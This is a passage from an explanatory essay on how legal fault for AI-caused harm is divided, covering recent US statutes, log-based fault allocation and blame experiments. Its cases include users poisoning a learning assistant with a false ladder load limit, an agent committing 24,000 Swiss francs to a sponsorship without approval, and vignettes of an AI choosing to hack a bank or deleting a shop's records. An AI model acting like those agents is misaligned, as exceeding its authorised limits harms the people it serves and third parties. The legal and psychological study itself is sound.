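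Full liability might also make deployers too cautious. A company that pays for the harm caused by every anonymous liar may demand identification from everyone, or stop its system from learning at all. The tool-hire firm would lose little by locking its load limits, but stopping a general-purpose assistant from learning might take away something that millions of honest users value. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their proposal could slow down smaller companies. These rules address much of this concern by dividing liability only among parties who were at fault. In a negligence case, a deployer that took reasonable care has no share, so it doesn't take on anyone else's.

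### California, Colorado and the Senate

California has ruled out one way for a defendant to reduce its share. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), the concern behind the bill is that learning systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers foresee, which makes it hard for courts to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blameworthiness.

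The tool-hire firm therefore couldn't say that its assistant had taught itself the false limit, but it could still blame the account holders. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". So the law has little effect on the deployer's main argument in cases of deliberate corruption. It also applies to the account holders, since they used the assistant, so they couldn't tell a court that it had spread the lie by itself.

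In California, the amount the firm would then pay depends partly on the type of loss. Since 1986 the state has generally kept joint and several liability for economic losses, such as medical bills, and used several liability for pain and suffering. If the customer's loss were $60,000 in economic losses and $40,000 for pain and suffering, the firm would owe 95 per cent of the economic losses and 30 per cent of the rest, a total of $69,000.

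Colorado has chosen relative fault for a narrower set of cases. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law with one about automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. When somebody sues under the state's discrimination laws over such a decision, the court decides how much of the fault belongs to the tool's developer and how much to its deployer. The law adds no joint and several liability beyond what already exists, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*. The law also voids contract terms that would make somebody else pay for a company's own violations.

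Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* explains that a developer isn't liable if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer hadn't intended, documented or advertised. That resembles New York's rule for manufacturers whose customers cut holes in safety gates. The Colorado rule could be too generous where the developer knew that many customers used its tool that way. It wouldn't apply to advice about a ladder, and even in a discrimination case it covers two companies in a supply chain, not outsiders who poison a hiring tool.

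In autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse the models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents.

This is the argument from incentives again, and holding users liable too partly answers the objection to it. Criminal penalties can also deter people who have no money to pay damages, although prosecutors still have to find them. But making both sides liable doesn't settle how they should share a loss. If a company and a vanished user are both liable for the same injury, the victim could recover from a small fraction of the damages to nearly all of them, depending on the rule.

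### Reading fault from the logs

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, notes that AB 316 and similar laws reject an AI system's autonomy as an excuse but don't specify how to divide responsibility between users and developers. Yao wants courts to use the interaction log to divide it. The log is a timestamped record of what users typed and what the system answered and did. The proposal is mainly about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

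A court would look at the particular step that caused the harm and use the log to answer four questions:

1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subtasks or tool use connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions that the system had?
4. Did it cross a high-risk line, for example by affecting third parties, without anyone confirming it?

In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao would therefore look first at whoever let the agent make large commitments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If the man had knowingly given it authority to sign contracts, his share of the fault would rise.

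In the ladder case, the harmful step was the nightly update that adopted the false limit. The firm's own rule permitted the update, and nobody confirmed it, although it changed the safety advice other customers would get. The fourth question is therefore quite a good way to expose the firm's failure.

The questions are less useful for judging the account holders, because Yao's cases mostly involve systems that do something a well-meaning user didn't want. If a user sets a harmless goal and the agent chooses a harmful way to reach it, Yao would generally hold the developer or deployer liable. That makes sense when the user wants a speaking slot, but it shouldn't protect users who set out to deceive people. A court would also need to look for evidence of purpose, such as identical wording from 40 accounts on one evening, or a message in which a user asks whether the lie worked.

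Yao's most useful suggestion is that the party controlling the logging should preserve a record that nobody can secretly alter, and that if the record is missing or suspiciously incomplete, a court could assume the missing evidence was unfavourable to that party or make it prove its case. Because the tool-hire firm wants the jury to assign 65 per cent of the fault to people who aren't in court, it should have to produce the chats that taught the assistant the false limit and show that they came from a coordinated group, not a few confused customers.

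If it can't, the court could leave the absent users out and compare only the firm with the customer. The firm would pay about $85,700 at the same 30-to-5 ratio, even in a state with several liability, which would give it a good reason to keep proper records.

Logs have limits as evidence. They won't show a document planted on a public website months before training, and 40 accounts in them may belong to one person. Keeping everything customers type also creates a privacy risk for the great majority, who never lied. A firm could reduce that risk by keeping only the chats that changed what its assistant tells other people, which a court would most need to see.

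## How people assign blame in experiments and press coverage

The jury in the ladder case and its percentages were invented. No experiment has asked people to judge a crowd that taught an assistant a lie, but researchers have tested several parts of the problem. Their results matter to deployers because juries often decide who was at fault and courts often rely on common sense about causation.

### A user, an AI and a bank

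*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants. All five used versions of one story. After a chat with a user called Henry Brown, a general-purpose AI breaks into hundreds of accounts at a bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

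In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions. In the first version, Brown tells the AI to make money by getting into accounts at that bank. Participants rated his blame at 86.7 and the AI's at 47.4. In the second, he asks only for money, and the AI decides to hack the bank. Participants then blamed Brown less (49.7) than the AI (73.7). In the third, the AI also sets its own goal, after Brown mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign. That hardly changed the ratings (49.4 for Brown and 73.2 for the AI), so people seem to have cared mainly about who chose the crime.

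The first version is the closest to deliberate corruption, but it is a case of misuse, because the story mentions no safeguard that Brown had to defeat. A user who spent hours getting past refusals might get more blame, but Brown's rating is already 87, so it couldn't be much higher.

Brown got more blame than the AI that did the hacking, which is a little surprising. Carro and Lagnado describe a 2024 experiment by Vanessa Cheung and colleagues in which one person instigated a harm and another carried it out, and participants generally picked the person who carried it out as the cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest the results differ because a human accomplice can refuse, whereas people see an AI that follows orders as a tool under somebody's control. Their third experiment, which swapped the roles, fits this explanation. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did, he got 87 for blame,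 about the same as when he gave the order, and the AI got 57.

Older studies of causal chains had similar results. In 2008 Lagnado and Shelley Channon found that people rate intentional and foreseeable actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional actions or physical events. In 2014 Kevin Reuter and colleagues found that people give little weight to who was closest to the harm if the earlier person broke a norm and the later one didn't. Most people would probably blame the 40 account holders more than the assistant, because the account holders chose the lie about the ladder and the assistant only adopted it.

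### Adding the developer

In their fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI to the first two versions of the story, and gave these to 160 new participants. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found before release that the AI could identify banks' systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the hack, the developer had skimped on security tests that could have revealed the problem. Brown had gone grocery shopping while the AI worked.

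| Blame out of 100 | Brown orders the hack | With developer added | AI chooses the hack | With developer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 86.7 | 87.5 | 49.7 | 36.4 |
| AI | 47.4 | 49.2 | 73.7 | 68.5 |
| Developer | – | 77.8 | – | 82.2 |

The presence of a reckless developer lowered Brown's rating as a cause only when he had not asked for a crime. In that version, his rating fell from 50.9 to 38.1, while the AI's fell from 79.5 to 73.3, a change that was not statistically significant. When Brown had ordered the hack, his rating was 82.0 without the developer and 85.7 with it.

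The reductions for the innocent Brown are less certain than they look because they come from comparing people recruited for two separate experiments, and the reductions in cause and blame are barely statistically significant. But the shopping trip should have made Brown look worse, so the developer's actual effect may be larger than the measured one.

For a deployer, the bottom row of the table matters most. *Causal superseding* (2015), by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, had shown that people see one contributor as less of a cause when another has broken a norm. That would explain why the developer's failings reduced the blame on an innocent user, but it should also have reduced the blame on the developer when Brown was a criminal. The developer's blame score was only slightly lower with a malicious user (77.8) than with an innocent one (82.2), a difference that could easily be chance.

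This seems to count against the argument that responsibility belongs to the last free wrongdoer. But the developer's conduct also differed between the versions, because it knew of the danger in one and had failed to look in the other. Knowing is usually worse, so it may have offset any reduction in the developer's blame due to Brown's malice. Separating the two effects would require pairing the same careless developer with a malicious user in one version and an innocent one in the other. Carro and Lagnado also had no version with a careful developer, so their results don't support blaming a company that had taken every reasonable precaution.

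When Brown ordered the hack, the three blame ratings added up to about 214, so people who can rate each party separately don't treat blame as a fixed total. Participants who had read about the developer put the likelihood of the loss without Brown at about 59 out of 100, compared with about 24 in the version with no developer. Perhaps they assumed that another user would have made the same request. They still blamed Brown just as much, which weakens the defense of an account holder who says that the customer would have fallen without her.

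### The same user with half the blame

The fifth experiment left out the developer and described the AI in more detail, as a language model that planned the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. When the AI had chosen the hack, these changes cut Brown's blame from 49.7 to 28.2 and his causal rating from 50.9 to 25.0, although he had made the same request. When he had ordered the hack, his blame stayed high, at 92.9.

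Carro and Lagnado connect this to work by Guy Grinfeld and colleagues (2020), who found that people hold each person less responsible when several people's actions were more than enough to cause the outcome. If that applies to the ladder, people will blame each of the 40 account holders less than they would blame a single liar. It may not apply, since Brown's blame barely fell whenever he had intended the crime. Nobody has tested this. All five experiments involve one user and one conversation, and nothing Brown types changes what the AI does for anyone else.

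Even if people did blame each member of a crowd less, it wouldn't follow that each deserves less blame. Brown can't be half as guilty just because someone mentioned the parts of the software, so at least one group of participants must have misjudged him. Surveys like these are good evidence of how juries may react, and they sometimes reveal a distinction that philosophers have missed, but they don't settle who ought to be blamed.

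### Mock jurors and the AI's share

Jurors dividing fault have less freedom than Carro and Lagnado's participants, because their percentages have to add up to 100. Nguyen and colleagues gave that task to 199 Americans with university degrees. After training in a simplified legal test of fault, each participant judged two of four stories about a $100,000 loss and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again.

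One story comes close to describing a corrupted learning system. An author emails his unpublished novel to an editor, who uploads it to a chatbot to get feedback. The company trains the chatbot on users' uploads, and the chatbot later gives strangers long excerpts from the novel, so the publisher cancels the book. As with the ladder, one user's input changes what the system tells other people. But the editor meant no harm, and neither did any other party whose fault the jurors could assess. In another story, a scammer uses a recording of a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping, but jurors couldn't assign him a share of the fault. The experiment therefore reveals little about how a jury would treat people who corrupt a system on purpose.

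About 36 per cent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. They did so in about 40 per cent of the answers about the novel and 37 per cent of those about an AI agent that deleted a shop's records, but in only 16 and 10 per cent of those about the two stories in which the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Some jurors thought the AI had some independence. Others gave it part of the fault but added that its deployer should have taught it better.

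In 71 of the 97 answers that blamed the AI (73 per cent), some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. By a second measure, this happened in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). One juror's percentages for the novel show how the two measures differ.

| | First answer | If the deployer took the AI's share | If all three rose in proportion | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10 | 10 | 11.8 | 25 |
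| Deployer | 40 | 55 | 47.1 | 30 |
| User | 35 | 35 | 41.2 | 45 |
| AI | 15 | – | – | – |

The first measure assumes that the deployer should take over the AI's entire share of the blame, so by that measure this juror gave the victim 15 points too many and the user 10. Those 25 points exceed the AI's original share because the deployer's own share also fell. The second measure assumes only that the remaining three should keep their old proportions, which means the victim got about 13 points too many and the user about 4. Another juror began with the same numbers and finished with 12, 47 and 41, which counts as a shift by the first measure but not by the second.

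The lower figure is the better evidence that jurors turned against victims and users. A juror who keeps the other three in proportion hasn't turned against anybody, and Nguyen and colleagues don't commit to the view that the deployer should absorb everything. For deliberate corruption, even the second measure may be too strict. If the account holders planted the assistant's error, it could be right for them to take over some of the assistant's share, but it would still be wrong for the customer to do so.

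If the tool-hire firm pays only for its own share of the fault and nobody can find the account holders, every 10 percentage points of fault that a jury shifts from the firm to the account holders costs the customer $10,000.

Other research suggests why people blame victims and users so readily. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants found fault with the human in every scenario, often for continuing to argue with the AI or for not trying a different one. "You can always just walk away," one said. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people chatbot replies designed to manipulate users, and some held the users responsible even for the manipulation. If a company accuses an injured user of misuse, jurors may be more receptive than the facts warrant.

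People may also judge who is to blame separately from who should pay. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and others in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm done by machines, but expected developers to pay more.

### Jurors near a threshold

In the third round, Nguyen and colleagues taught the jurors how their percentages of fault would determine payments and gave them a calculator that showed the result as they typed. Some learned only rules under which payments change gradually. The rest learned one rule with a threshold, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability. A juror who disliked the outcome under such a rule could avoid that outcome by shifting a few percentage points of fault.

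After jurors learned about a threshold, only 10 of their 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that hadn't learned about it. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they raised the share of answers on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The most useful result concerns joint and several liability. Before learning that rule, jurors assigned the deployer no fault in 58 answers, and after learning it they changed only two of those to assign some. This supports the researchers' claim that their proposed rule for generative AI would tempt few jurors to blame innocent companies.

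The few who crossed the 50 per cent line never mentioned the money. One raised the deployer's share from 10 per cent to 51, exactly enough to make it liable for the user's share too, and assumed that the company had led the editor to think uploads were safe, though nothing in the story suggested this. Another cut the victim's share from 50 per cent to 49, which restored his right to compensation, but gave almost word for word the same reasons as in the previous round.

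Real juries may bend the rules more often than the jurors in the experiment did. The researchers didn't tell the jurors which parties could afford to pay, whereas at the ladder trial everyone would notice that the liars were missing. The jurors also worked alone, with no real victim in front of them. For contributory negligence, fewer than a quarter of the answers started close enough to the threshold to be a good test. A 2012 study of actual verdicts by Eli Best and John Donohue, which Nguyen and colleagues mention, found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50 per cent of the fault in states where doing so eliminates the award. Those states may differ in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to rely too heavily on the small effect in the experiment.

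### Tay in the newspapers

Most people who formed a view about Tay got their facts from the news. Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019), in *Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture*, examined 56 stories from Spanish- and English-language news sites. Forty per cent of the stories identified Twitter users as responsible, and 17 per cent identified Microsoft. A third described an orchestrated attack, which was Microsoft's explanation, and about a fifth repeated remarks by its chief executive, Satya Nadella.

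A third of the stories also treated Tay as a human being or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed. Only 12 per cent presented women or the ethnic and religious groups Tay had insulted as the victims.

Writing about a chatbot as if it were a child may shift blame away from the company that made it. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for wrongs by AI systems among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it more responsibility, about 4 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale, and gave the company about 3 fewer. This was only a correlation, and because the shares had to total 100, a larger share for the AI meant a smaller share for someone else. In one of Joo's later experiments, participants who read that the AI was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking and had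 a dog saw more of a mind in it. Joo concludes from the research as a whole that seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more.

Shank and DeSanti (2018) found in *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations* that when an AI's actions led to a moral violation, people judged the AI's conduct to be more wrong, but not the conduct of the organisation, the programmers or the users.

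Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no link between how much fault jurors assigned to an AI and how much of a mind they saw in the systems they used themselves. The researchers asked about different systems from the ones in the stories, and they had just trained the jurors in a legal test, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A humanised chatbot may sway newspaper readers more than it sways people who have to apply a definition of fault.

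Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the coverage was misleading and served Microsoft's interests. Their sample is small and comes mostly from outlets that were popular or influential in Spain, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. They also didn't study what readers came to believe. Some reporters may have repeated Microsoft's account because nobody outside the company knew how the attack had worked. That would explain why they wrote about an attack, but not why so few treated the people Tay insulted as victims.

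In their own view, everyone who dealt with Tay shares responsibility for what it did, but only those who developed, designed and released it have to account for it. Users should answer for their own messages and not for Tay's. That is reasonable for the remarks Tay made unprompted, but too generous to a user who told Tay to repeat a slur, because the user chose the words and intended Tay to post them. Carro and Lagnado's participants would probably disagree with that view too, since they blamed Brown most when he had told the AI exactly what to do.
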